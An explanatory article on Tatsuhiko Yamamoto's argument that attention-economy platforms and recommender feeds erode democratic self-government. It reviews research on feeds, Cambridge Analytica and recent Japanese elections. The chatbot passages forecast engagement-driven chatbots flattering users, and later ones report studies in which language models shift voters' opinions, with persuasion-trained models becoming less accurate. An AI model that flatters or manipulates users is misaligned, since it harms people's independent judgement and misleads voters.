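# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on the attention economy as a threat to democratic self-government

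## Who is Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, and what is the attention economy?

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, born in 1976, is a professor of constitutional law at Keio University in Tokyo who studies how digital technology affects privacy, personal autonomy and democracy. Much of his recent work concerns the attention economy, a business model in which companies use free content to capture people's scarce attention and time, which they then sell, mainly to advertisers. Most social media platforms earn their money this way. Yamamoto thinks that the model damages the conditions citizens need to govern themselves, and that constitutional law, which developed to restrain governments, has to respond.

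### Career and public roles

Yamamoto graduated from Keio's Faculty of Law in 1999, finished his doctoral coursework there in 2005 and taught at Toin University of Yokohama before returning to Keio's Law School. In lectures from February 2024, published as Wakabayashi and Yamamoto's *サイバーセキュリティと民主主義* (*Cybersecurity and Democracy*), he described how he came to his subject. His master's thesis dealt with the privacy of genetic information, and his supervisor scolded him for choosing a topic so far from constitutional law. The thesis left him with a lasting interest in probability. An insurer that knows a customer's genes, for example, could raise the premium based on the likelihood of a cancer that may never develop.

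Profiling, or inferring a person's traits, weaknesses or likely behaviour from data, raises the same difficulty outside medicine. In *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* (*Is an AI Society in Harmony with the Constitution Possible?*), an early set of slides for the communications ministry, Yamamoto imagined a company's AI screening system rejecting a student for a job. The student suspects that a social media connection to an activist, or an old "like", was the reason, but the company treats its reasons as a trade secret. Other employers use the same system and also reject the student, who ends up drifting between low-paid jobs.

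The pandemic drew Yamamoto's attention to the power that technology companies have over governments. He sat on the expert panel for Japan's contact-tracing app. Google and Apple controlled the phone interface that the app needed and offered it only to national health authorities, one app per country, so Japan had to reorganise a project that a civic technology group had been leading. France decided that public health was a matter of sovereignty and built its own app. Yamamoto saw private firms setting the terms for public health, one of the state's oldest tasks, and began to ask what constitutional lawyers should do about it.

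Outside the Law School, he is deputy director of the Keio Global Research Institute, according to a 2026 profile by the Science Council of Japan. In June 2024 the institute opened the X Dignity Center, which studies what human dignity means as AI advances. He directs it together with a neuroscientist, a historian of political thought and a scholar of medieval English literature (Yamamoto 2024, *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities*). In government, he was deputy chair of the study group on online information that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up in 2023, and he chaired its working group, which first met in January 2024.

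Yamamoto also has ties to industry. He chaired the expert panel that wrote the final report on democracy in the digital age (2024) for LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! News in Japan. Dentsu, the advertising company, takes part in the X Dignity Center, and the president of the Yomiuri newspaper group was among the first advisers Yamamoto announced. Newspapers compete with platforms for readers and advertising, so some of his allies have commercial reasons to welcome a case against the platforms, though that doesn't make the case wrong.

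### The main works

Yamamoto edited *AIと憲法* (2018), or *AI and the Constitution*, with seven other contributors. Its chapters run from privacy and self-determination to democracy, elections and criminal law. In *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, a review of the book, Yokota (2019) highlighted its claim that people in Japan tend to think of a constitution only as a set of limits on the state, and overlook that it also obliges the state to act so that constitutional principles hold in the marketplace. This claim contributed to Yamamoto's later argument.

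In January 2022, Yamamoto issued a joint statement with Fujio Toriumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. In *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022) attributed false information, online abuse and political division to a single cause, the way platforms make money. They proposed "informational health", a balanced and informed intake of information that gives people some resistance to falsehood. They published a book together that July.

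Yamamoto then discussed the idea with people who work with it. *アテンション・エコノミーのジレンマ* (*The Dilemma of the Attention Economy*, 2024) consists largely of dialogues, including ones with an executive of the magazine publisher Bungeishunju, a media law scholar and a data protection lawyer. Its recurring question is whether people surrounded by these services still make their own decisions.

The four-volume series *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law* (2025) extends the discussion from users to the state. Its volumes cover, in turn, states, power, democracy and social infrastructure such as schools and hospitals. The title draws on Thomas Hobbes, who compared the state to the sea monster Leviathan, and Yamamoto compares the platforms to the land monster Behemoth. In *Publication of the Series "Monsterizing Platform Power and Law" (4 Volumes)*, Yamamoto and Kawashima (2025) recalled Donald Trump's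 inauguration that January, when the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google sat close to the Trump family. Much of the press took this as a sign that the businessmen were submitting to the president. Yamamoto and Kawashima thought it could as easily be seen as a sign that they were steering him, and declined to predict which power would win. Yamamoto is less hostile to the platforms than the series title suggests. In the lectures with Wakabayashi, he credited them with suspending Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and with helping opponents of military regimes in Southeast Asia.

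### Where the idea comes from

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive psychologist who later won a Nobel prize, introduced the idea behind the attention economy in the late 1960s. His line "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" is still quoted, including in November in *Quote of the day by Herbert A. Simon* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), an article for technology readers. Taking in information uses up attention. When the supply of information grows but the day stays the same length, attention becomes scarce and therefore commands a price.

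Michael Goldhaber, an American writer, put forward the term "attention economy" in 1997. Tim Wu, the Columbia University law professor who coined "network neutrality", made it a concern for lawyers. Wu belongs to the New Brandeis school, whose members want competition law to protect democracy as well as economic efficiency, and he advised President Biden from 2021 to 2023. Wu argues that companies now compete for every second of the day, including hours with friends and family that previously were not commercial. Yamamoto finds Wu's wording a little emotional but accepts the substance of his argument.

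Yamamoto's own definition starts with each person's fixed amount of free time. Platforms draw in that time with free content and services, turn it into advertising value and sell it to advertisers. He adds that sensational content multiplies as a result, and he treats this as part of what the term means. This causal claim needs separate evidence, because the platforms' financial accounts show only that they sell attention. Platforms also depend on this model to different degrees. In the discussion after the lecture, a consultant pointed out that Facebook earned more than 90 percent of its revenue from advertising, while large Chinese companies such as Tencent earned large shares from games and finance.

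Yamamoto often hears the objection that the attention economy is nothing new, because commercial television also gave away programmes and sold the audience to advertisers. In *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"* (Yamamoto and Nagai, 2025), a conversation with a Dentsu executive, he grants the resemblance but answers that Japanese broadcasters chased ratings under a legal duty to the public. The airwaves have room for only so many stations, so the state licenses them, and the Broadcasting Act requires them to be politically fair and not to distort the facts. Yamamoto believes the tension between satisfying advertisers and obeying the Act made broadcasters more creative, and this tension is the "dilemma" in the title of his 2024 book.

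Smartphones let anyone compete for the same attention without a licence or a duty of fairness. Platforms rank newspaper reporting and strangers' posts in one list, so newspapers have to compete with those posts for clicks. Yamamoto doesn't want to restore the old order unchanged. He and Toriumi described it as a set of "privileged circles" in which a few professionals spoke and everyone else listened. In his March 2026 slides for Tottori Prefecture, *情報空間の現状と「情報的健康」* (*The Present State of the Information Space and "Informational Health"*), he described free access to information and the chance for anyone to earn a living by publishing as a kind of democratisation.

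### How a feed chooses

Television stations knew roughly how many people were watching, but not which moment made a particular viewer stay. Platforms can measure that. In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, the sociologist Törnberg (2026) argues that by doing so they made attention "quantified, priced and tradeable".

The tool that does this is a recommender system, software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders or selects content accordingly. In outline, the service records what a user opens, skips, likes and watches to the end. From these records and those of other people, the software estimates how likely the user is to react to each item it could show next, and puts the likeliest near the top. The service then records how the user responds and uses that in the next round of predictions.

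Platforms measure users' clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, which are together called engagement. Advertisers often pay by the number of people who see an advertisement, so a user who stays ten minutes longer is worth more money. Yamamoto dates the sharp improvement in recommendations to the mid-2010s, when platforms adopted more advanced machine-learning models and could fit their suggestions to each user's habits of mind.

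Platforms differ in how they do this. At Keio University's discussion *The Accelerating Attention Economy and the Future of Social Media* (2025), which Yamamoto did not attend, the social media researcher Tsukasa Tanihara said that TikTok adapts most closely to a user's tastes. YouTube, he said, shows borderline harmful videos to fewer people and favours established news organisations. On X, about half of the "For You" feed comes from accounts that the user doesn't follow. More broadly, Tanihara argued that users and software shape the result together. When people pick partisan videos, the system learns from the choice and offers more.

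Yamamoto uses two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why some content does well in this loop. System 1 is fast, reflexive thinking, such as flinching at a loud noise or reading an angry face at a glance. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and a voter needs it to compare two parties' tax plans. Everyone uses both. A swipe or a click takes a fraction of a second, so a service that earns money from them has a reason to appeal to System 1. Toriumi and Yamamoto concluded that this business model wears down System 2, on which democratic discussion depends. Yamamoto told an audience in 2024 that he himself opens TikTok and finds that half an hour has gone.

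Kahneman's terms refer to two ways of thinking, not two places in the brain. Yamamoto sometimes goes further and writes about technologies that stimulate the "reptilian brain". Many neuroscientists reject that idea, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### What the law assumes

Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of expression, and the Supreme Court has read it as protecting audiences as well as speakers. In a case about taking notes in a courtroom, the court held that people need the opportunity to encounter and take in varied opinions, knowledge and information, both to develop as individuals and to make democracy work. Lawyers call this the freedom to know. Yamamoto suspects that a feed may restrict that freedom in practice if it narrows what people take in without giving them a real choice.

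However, constitutions traditionally bind the state and not companies. Yamamoto explains that in medieval Europe a person lived under the church and a feudal lord as well as a king. Once the modern state had pushed those rival powers aside, it was the one power individuals faced, so it made sense to write constitutions that bound only the state. A publisher could invoke Article 21 against a ministry that suppressed a news article, but Article 21 gives neither publisher nor reader a direct claim against a platform that ranks the same article so low that nobody scrolls to it. This is why the argument in *AI and the Constitution* matters so much to Yamamoto. If the constitution also obliges the state to uphold constitutional principles in the market, the state may have to take action on platforms even though the constitution doesn't bind them directly.

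Any such action conflicts with the marketplace of ideas, the doctrine that bad speech should be defeated by other speech, not by the state. On this view, harmful ideas lose out once opponents answer them, so officials should not sort good information from bad. The doctrine is based on the assumption that audiences hear those answers and weigh them. Yamamoto doubts that platforms work this way, since speakers there compete less to persuade people than to provoke them and collect page views.

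Yamamoto gives the shortest statement of his thesis in *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, a 2026 conference abstract. He argues that social media companies profit by exploiting reflexes that people are barely aware of, and that recommender systems make them very good at it. As a result, sensational and false material spreads, society splits into hostile camps, and citizens lose the capacity for reasoned criticism that democracy needs. He concludes that democracies should bring the power of the large technology companies under a "Constitution for Technology", and that the law should stop assuming that citizens are invulnerable to manipulation.

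## How could recommender algorithms undermine democratic self-government?

Yamamoto argues that when feeds reward quick reactions, stimulating posts crowd out accurate ones. As a result, citizens gradually lose shared facts, exposure to varied views and the confidence to speak moderately. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### How stimulation can beat accuracy

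In slides for the communications ministry's study group, Yamamoto described a shift from a "competition of ideas" to a "competition of stimulation". He borrowed an image from the columnist Jemima Kelly, in which public debate moves from the agora, the square where Greek citizens argued, to the theatre of Dionysus, the god of wine. When posts compete to stimulate, even a good answer to a false claim can reach fewer people than the claim, because it excites fewer people and the algorithm therefore shows it to fewer.

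Yamamoto relies here on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen released through the press in 2021. In his lectures with Wakabayashi, he said they showed that Facebook knew hatred and anger raised engagement and let this continue. He also suggested that the platforms' business could hardly function without abusive posts.

A reporter may spend a week checking a story, while someone else can produce a provocative article in minutes by using AI or rewriting what was on television. If the second article gets more clicks, it earns more, and publishers have less reason to pay for reporting like the first.

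A small example, with invented posts and numbers, shows how a ranking formula can produce this result. A platform predicts how many of every 1,000 viewers will react to a post, then counts each like as 1 point, each comment as 5 and each share as 10. The day before a local vote, it ranks two posts. One falsely claims that officials have shredded ballots, and the other is a calm correction from the election office.

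| Invented post | Likes | Comments | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 + 150 + 200 = 390 |
| Correction | 60 | 4 | 6 | 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 |

The correction gets more likes, but the false claim scores almost three times as high and ranks first. If 10,000 people see the top post and 3,000 see the one below it, the predicted rates mean that people share the false claim 200 times and the correction 18 times. Viewers are about three times as likely to share the false claim, but because more people see it, it gets about eleven times as many shares.

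This imaginary company's formula has no term for accuracy, so it promoted the false post without anyone deciding to promote a lie. Some of the comments that raised the false post's ranking may have come from people objecting to it. If the company had counted only likes, the correction would have ranked first.

Even a correction that reaches people may not undo the damage. Yamamoto writes that Shinsuke Shimojo, a cognitive psychologist at the California Institute of Technology, told him that viewers can consciously reject a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or audio recording) while the impression it made stays with them. Whoever publishes first therefore has an advantage.

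### What citizens lose

Deliberation suffers when people no longer share basic information. Yamamoto believes that discussion based on reliable information makes political decisions more legitimate and more sensible. For example, a town can't usefully debate how to pay for a new hospital if half its residents wrongly believe that the old one is staying open. Abuse also harms deliberation, because moderate people stop feeling safe enough to speak. The people who keep speaking may then seem more representative of the public than they are.

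A feed could also harm voters' autonomy, even if everything in it were true. Tim Wu calls the users of personalised feeds a "captive audience", a term from older disputes about messages that people couldn't avoid. In one Japanese case, a lawyer sued the city of Osaka for playing commercials on its trains, arguing that passengers had a right not to hear them. The lawyer appealed to the Supreme Court and lost.

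Unlike those passengers, a social media user can close the app, but Yamamoto thinks endless scrolling and well-chosen recommendations make it hard to stop. Talking to Nagai, the Dentsu executive, he compared users who click on one recommendation after another to Pavlov's dog. Nagai answered that nobody can sort through so much information alone, and that a good algorithm saves people effort and helps them avoid mistakes.

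Yamamoto agreed that people may hand over some decisions, provided they choose which ones. Otherwise, he argued, they would have no principled objection to somebody else using an algorithm to decide for them in the name of the good of society. He also fears that people who get used to algorithms deciding for them in daily life will accept it in politics.

The third harm falls on citizens as a group, who have to live under decisions that some of them opposed. Yamamoto fears feeds will form hostile "tribes", and in his 2026 abstract he likens the result to "religious wars" driven by algorithms. The comparison comes from constitutional history. After Catholics and Protestants had fought across Europe, states separated religion from government and left faith to the individual, which let people who disagreed about God share public institutions. Yamamoto believes feeds are bringing divisions based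 on faith back into public life, with each camp attached to its own story and hard to persuade with evidence.

### Chatbots as private filter bubbles

Yamamoto now applies the argument to generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. A feed chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for one person. In his Tottori slides, Yamamoto warned that competition for engagement tends to make chatbots more flattering, especially once advertising funds them. A voter who asks a chatbot whether the mayor is corrupt might get sympathy and a more persuasive case for what she already suspects.

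The 2026 abstract adds "cognitive offloading", which means letting a machine do one's thinking. Yamamoto expects the combination to create "ultimate filter bubbles" that offer emotional "therapy" in place of evidence. These could be harder to escape than an echo chamber, where other people might object, because nobody else sees the mistake in a private chat.

This part of the argument is largely a forecast. A chatbot could also give the voter a calm correction, and which answer she gets depends partly on what its maker rewards. The experiments described below tested feeds rather than chatbots, so they can't settle the question.

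### What is wrong with a comfortable bubble?

Yamamoto's students often ask him what harm there is in being surrounded by information they like. He tells them how he found the subject of his master's thesis, genetic privacy, after coming across a book about genes in a shop. A system that chose everything based on his past reading would probably never have shown him that book.

The story is strongest as an argument against perfect personalisation, which real feeds don't achieve. X, for example, already shows people many posts from accounts they don't follow. However, a feed that ranks posts by immediate reactions is unlikely to offer a discovery whose value takes years to become clear, as it did with Yamamoto's.

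Yamamoto admits that bubbles give people comfort and security, and that telling people to leave them is delicate. He thinks the disagreement is about what happiness means. Someone who judges a society by adding up pleasures has little reason to object to a bubble whose occupant is content. Yamamoto points to the philosopher John Rawls, who rejected that approach in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls thought people also have an interest in being able to examine and change their aims. A bubble could weaken that ability without causing any discomfort.

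Yamamoto only sketches this reply, and a student could fairly answer that people may choose comfort over self-examination. His political worry is harder to dismiss, because voters make decisions for one another, and a mistake one voter makes by choosing comfort may harm a neighbour. Yamamoto adds that a society split into bubbles would suit an oppressive government.

### What feeds promote

Researchers have tested parts of the chain on real feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds that X offered American users in 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts in order of time, while the algorithmic feed added and reordered posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied about 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 percent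 in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied about 22 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 27 percent in the algorithmic one.

These figures support Yamamoto's claim that the competition for reactions pushes journalism aside. They don't show that false posts do better than accurate ones, because the researchers sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, not by accuracy. Entertainment also gained more than activism did.

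The evidence on whether hostile posts draw more engagement is mixed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite several studies in which sensational, moralising or toxic posts drew more engagement. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though both kinds got more than other posts. Stray and colleagues also cite growing evidence that most users rarely see misleading or untrustworthy material.

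Recommender algorithms also don't always make filter bubbles worse. Among Democrats in the X study, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political content in the chronological feed and 9.3 percent in the algorithmic one. Both feeds were very one-sided, but the algorithmic one was slightly less so. Much of the one-sidedness came from the accounts these users followed, although the algorithm may have suggested some of those accounts earlier.

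### What feeds do to their users

In the best-known early experiments, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what users saw during the 2020 US election. They replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. In 2023 they reported that these changes had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, which seemed to clear the platforms of blame.

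Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. They randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who moved in the other direction didn't change.

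The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and people tend to keep following such accounts after switching the algorithm off. An experiment that only removes the algorithm would therefore miss its earlier influence. One reason for caution is that the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

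Neither switch changed affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party and its supporters. This hostility comes closest to what Yamamoto fears when he speaks of religious war. Researchers had to target particular kinds of posts to affect it.

Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts lower in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Compared with users whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder.

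These estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no such difference in a survey afterwards. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

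Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One ranked compassionate or curious posts higher and insults lower, and another added reliable news. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers equate this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

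Together, these two experiments are good evidence that ranking can affect political hostility, at least slightly. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, since the extensions worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

The case that recommender algorithms erode shared facts is weaker. Even the ranking that added reliable news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. None of these results concern how well people reason, which is central to Yamamoto's thesis.

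The findings on engagement also count against his suggestion that platforms can hardly operate without abuse. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in engagement when they removed most of the hostile posts. In the longer experiment, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. A company might be able to make its feed less hostile without losing much money, though neither team measured advertising income.

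### What the competition does to politicians

Törnberg thinks much of this research "measured the wrong thing". In his view, media change politics mainly by changing what politicians must do to be heard. Radio favoured Franklin Roosevelt, who could sound as if he were talking to each family at home. Social media favours politicians who name enemies, warn of threats and break taboos, which Törnberg believes gives the radical right an advantage. Outrageous politicians get more attention, which gives others a reason to copy them.

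If he is right, experiments on individual users would miss most of the effect, because people with calmer feeds still live in the same country and have the same politicians as people with angry ones. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure how politicians and journalists would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

*Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025), a preliminary paper, provides some evidence for Törnberg's claim about incentives. Motte analysed all tweets by members of the US Congress from 2017 to 2022 and found that toxic ones earned considerably more engagement. Politicians who were rarely toxic gained more from a toxic tweet than those who were often toxic. To show that politicians respond to these incentives, researchers would need to compare how the same people speak before and after a platform changes its ranking.

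## What does Yamamoto conclude from Cambridge Analytica and later elections?

Yamamoto takes the Cambridge Analytica affair as proof that anyone with enough personal data can interfere with how voters think, and concludes that the law should protect that data. He uses later events in Japan to argue that false and inflammatory posts spread because people earn money from them. The evidence for the second argument is better, but nobody has yet shown that either profiling or paid posts decided an election.

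### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica* (US Federal Trade Commission, 2019) describes how the firm got its data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, paid Facebook users to take a personality survey through an app. When about half of them refused to let the app see their Facebook profiles, the organisers added a promise not to download names or other identifying information, but the app still collected users' Facebook IDs.

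At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends. Some 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and Kogan obtained data through them on 50 to 65 million friends who had not taken the survey. Facebook later put the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

Kogan compared the survey answers with the pages people had liked. If outgoing people tended to like certain pages, he could guess that a friend who liked the same pages was outgoing too. He scored people on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the firm matched the scores to American voter records. The commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users. Facebook agreed to pay 5 billion dollars to settle wider privacy charges.

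Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported to Parliament in October 2020 after her staff had reviewed about 700 terabytes of material. Cambridge Analytica had claimed to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which she thought was probably exaggerated. Its methods were mostly standard, and some of its own staff doubted that they worked well. She found that the firm had not worked on the Brexit referendum, beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party. Neither regulator established that the firm had changed anyone's vote, though neither was trying to measure that.

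### What Yamamoto makes of it

In his 2024 lectures, Yamamoto said Cambridge Analytica was alleged to have identified people who were easily fooled by fake news, shown them more of it and so manipulated their votes. He then mentioned a book by Christopher Wylie, a former employee, who called the technique a psychological weapon of mass destruction. Immediately afterwards, Yamamoto said it had become clear that AI and algorithms can reach deep into people's minds and control them.

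The affair doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It shows that a company secretly profiled tens of millions of people for political campaigns, but not that the profiles gave the company any power over them. The commission described personality scores, not a measure of who was easily fooled. Yamamoto also offers the affair as an example of platforms' power, although Cambridge Analytica was an outside firm that exploited Facebook's loose rules.

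Yamamoto's practical conclusion is that data protection can control manipulation "upstream", as he put it in slides for the communications ministry. A manipulator has to collect data, infer a person's weakness, choose a message and deliver it. Regulators can stop a firm from taking data about users' friends, or make it disclose its profiling, without judging anyone's opinions. If they step in only when the message is delivered, they have to decide whether it is false or harmful. Yamamoto also proposes a freedom of cognitive process, a right against deliberate interference with how a person thinks.

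The case for protecting data at the first stage doesn't depend on whether Cambridge Analytica was good at persuasion. Kogan was able to profile so many people only because Facebook let his app collect their data through their friends.

### Does it help to know the voter?

If profiling gave campaigns deep control, a message matched to someone's profile should work much better than a good message sent to everyone. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this with American policy adverts in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tried the adverts on one group of people to learn which worked on whom, then used the results to choose adverts for others. In their first experiment, the matched adverts beat the alternatives by an average of 70 percent or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policies, and matching on more than one characteristic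 brought no further gain, which casts doubt on the value of a firm selling 5,000 pieces of data per voter.

A chatbot can adapt to a person during a conversation, which an advert can't. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and party. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that people would move towards its position were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. This is the best evidence for Yamamoto's view of profiling, though the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

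A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that tailoring a conversation to the person added less than one percentage point to a language model's persuasive effect. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

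Persuading people about candidates is harder than persuading them about policies, because many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for adverts in earlier elections. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

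So AI can change political opinions, as Yamamoto fears, but mostly by supplying arguments rather than by finding a voter's secret weakness. Many of those arguments were accurate, and voters are entitled to hear them. The false ones are dangerous, and data protection would do little about them, because a chatbot can make a persuasive false argument to someone it knows nothing about. Researchers had also recruited these people to hold a political conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to start one.

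### Posts that pay

Yamamoto compares removing false posts one at a time to a game of Whac-A-Mole. He argues that more will keep appearing unless the way platforms and their users make money changes. One of his examples is a YouTuber who filmed himself making citizen's arrests and said he had wanted advertising income and fame.

His main example is the false posts that spread while people were waiting for rescue after the earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. The previous summer, X had begun paying some subscribers a share of advertising revenue if their posts drew enough views. Yamamoto blamed people who will use any shocking words or images, true or false, to get views and make money.

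Yuya Shibuya, who studies online information at the University of Tokyo, has looked at the posts themselves. Furuta (2026) recounted in *候補者本人の声は、1.5%しか届かなかった* (*The Candidates' Own Voices Reached Only 1.5%*) that large numbers of near-identical posts circulated on X. Researchers estimated that more than 90 percent of the copies came from accounts whose owners did not normally use Japanese. People in Japan call such accounts "impression zombies".

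Somebody who copies a post in a language they don't use probably isn't trying to influence a Japanese debate, so money is the most natural explanation. Shibuya is more careful, because Noto was the first major disaster in Japan after X changed its payments and there is no comparable disaster under the old rules to compare it with. Shibuya treats Noto as an example of how much a platform change might alter the flow of information, and says the case can't establish cause.

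### Deepfakes and fake crowds

Shimojo, the psychologist who told Yamamoto about the impression that deepfakes leave behind, fears that this impression could affect political judgement and allow someone to manipulate an election. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) offer some support for this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who said they believed the warning.

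Voters usually know much more about a candidate than those participants knew about the stranger in the video, so the effect in an election may be weaker. Shibuya (2025), in *Elections and Social Media*, confirmed that AI-generated videos in Japan's 2024 lower house election made prominent politicians appear to support particular policies. But according to Shibuya, the prevailing view was that generative AI had not yet fundamentally affected elections as a whole.

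Yamamoto also worries about "fake crowds", groups of accounts that make an opinion look more common than it is. A thousand fake accounts can persuade a moderate voter that her neighbours all disagree with her, even though each account has little influence alone. He cites a 2023 Microsoft report on X accounts that posed as American voters and posted about gun control and race, and Russian "troll factories" that produce propaganda in bulk.

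Japan may have had its own case of foreign interference. In an article for *Toyo Keizai Online* in July 2026, Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies online media at the International University of Japan, warned that AI and bots had made such interference a realistic concern in the 2025 upper house election. Even firm proof that somebody had tried to influence voters would not show that they had succeeded.

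### The Hyogo election of 2024

In September 2024 the assembly of Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe, unanimously passed a motion of no confidence in the governor, Motohiko Saito. Officials had accused him of bullying staff, and critics objected to how he had treated a whistleblower. He lost his post, ran again in November and won. During the campaign, unverified claims about the candidates spread on YouTube and social media, and short clips from longer recordings helped them spread.

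Yamamoto discussed the race in *刺激的な投稿、思考極端化するSNS「宗教戦争のよう」* (*Provocative Posts, Social Media That Radicalises Thinking "Like a Religious War"*), a *Kobe Shimbun* interview from 22 July 2026. The interviewer writes in the introduction that social media had come to sway elections such as this one. Yamamoto again blamed algorithms and drew his comparison with religious war, but he put his hopes in younger people's willingness to compromise. The same newspaper traced the debate behind Japan's 2026 election law partly to this race.

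Others share the view that social media affected the outcome. Yamaguchi (2026) wrote in *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms* that excitement online had clearly begun to connect with votes and results in 2024. In an exit poll by NHK, the public broadcaster, 30 percent of Hyogo voters named social media and video sites as the source they had relied on most, ahead of newspapers and television, and more than 70 percent of that group voted for Saito. But people who already liked Saito and distrusted the press had good reason to go to YouTube, so we can't tell from the poll how many changed their minds there.

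Shibuya's team collected YouTube videos about the race from the first day of the campaign to the day of the count. Long videos got more views than clips of 60 seconds or less. The leading channels belonged to certain candidates and popular political commentators, while established news organisations struggled. Shibuya took this as a sign that viewers were spending time on subjects that interested them instead of reacting to short provocations.

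This doesn't fit well with Yamamoto's picture of voters led by their reflexes, because these viewers were choosing to spend time on politics. People can still watch a long video uncritically, and Shibuya warned that viewers tend to stay with channels they agree with.

Voters may also have had few alternatives. Japanese news organisations cut back their election coverage during campaigns to be fair to every candidate, and Shibuya thinks this left a "news vacuum" that YouTube filled. Yamamoto praises the duty of fairness, but the caution that comes with it may have sent voters in Hyogo to the platforms.

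Tadamasa Kimura, a cultural anthropologist at Rikkyo University, puts more weight on distrust. He told Hirohata (2026), in *「中間」の意見学ぶ意識を* (*Learning from Opinions in the Middle*), that deep-rooted criticism of the mass media and vested interests was intensifying the fervour around elections, and that the media had to change their attitudes. If he is right, an algorithm that promoted calmer content would leave much of the anger in place.

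### The Okinawa election of 2026

On 13 September 2026, Genta Koja, a former deputy mayor of Naha, defeated Okinawa's governor, Denny Tamaki, by 423,124 votes to 276,060. Akinai (2026) reported the result in *沖縄県知事選、無所属新人の古謝玄太氏が初当選* (*Newcomer Genta Koja Wins Okinawa Governor's Race*). Six regional newspapers, with Shibuya's help, examined what was on YouTube during the campaign.

They counted 7,819 videos with 182.73 million views. The official accounts of the two main candidates received about 1.5 percent of those views, or roughly 2.7 million. Reporters then divided up the 100 most-viewed videos and judged their slant. Sixty were negative about Tamaki and none were positive about him, while none were negative about Koja. According to Furuta, the videos critical of Tamaki drew about 35 million views, and those favourable to Koja about 28 million. Negative videos aren't necessarily false,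 and critics could point to Tamaki's eight-year record in office.

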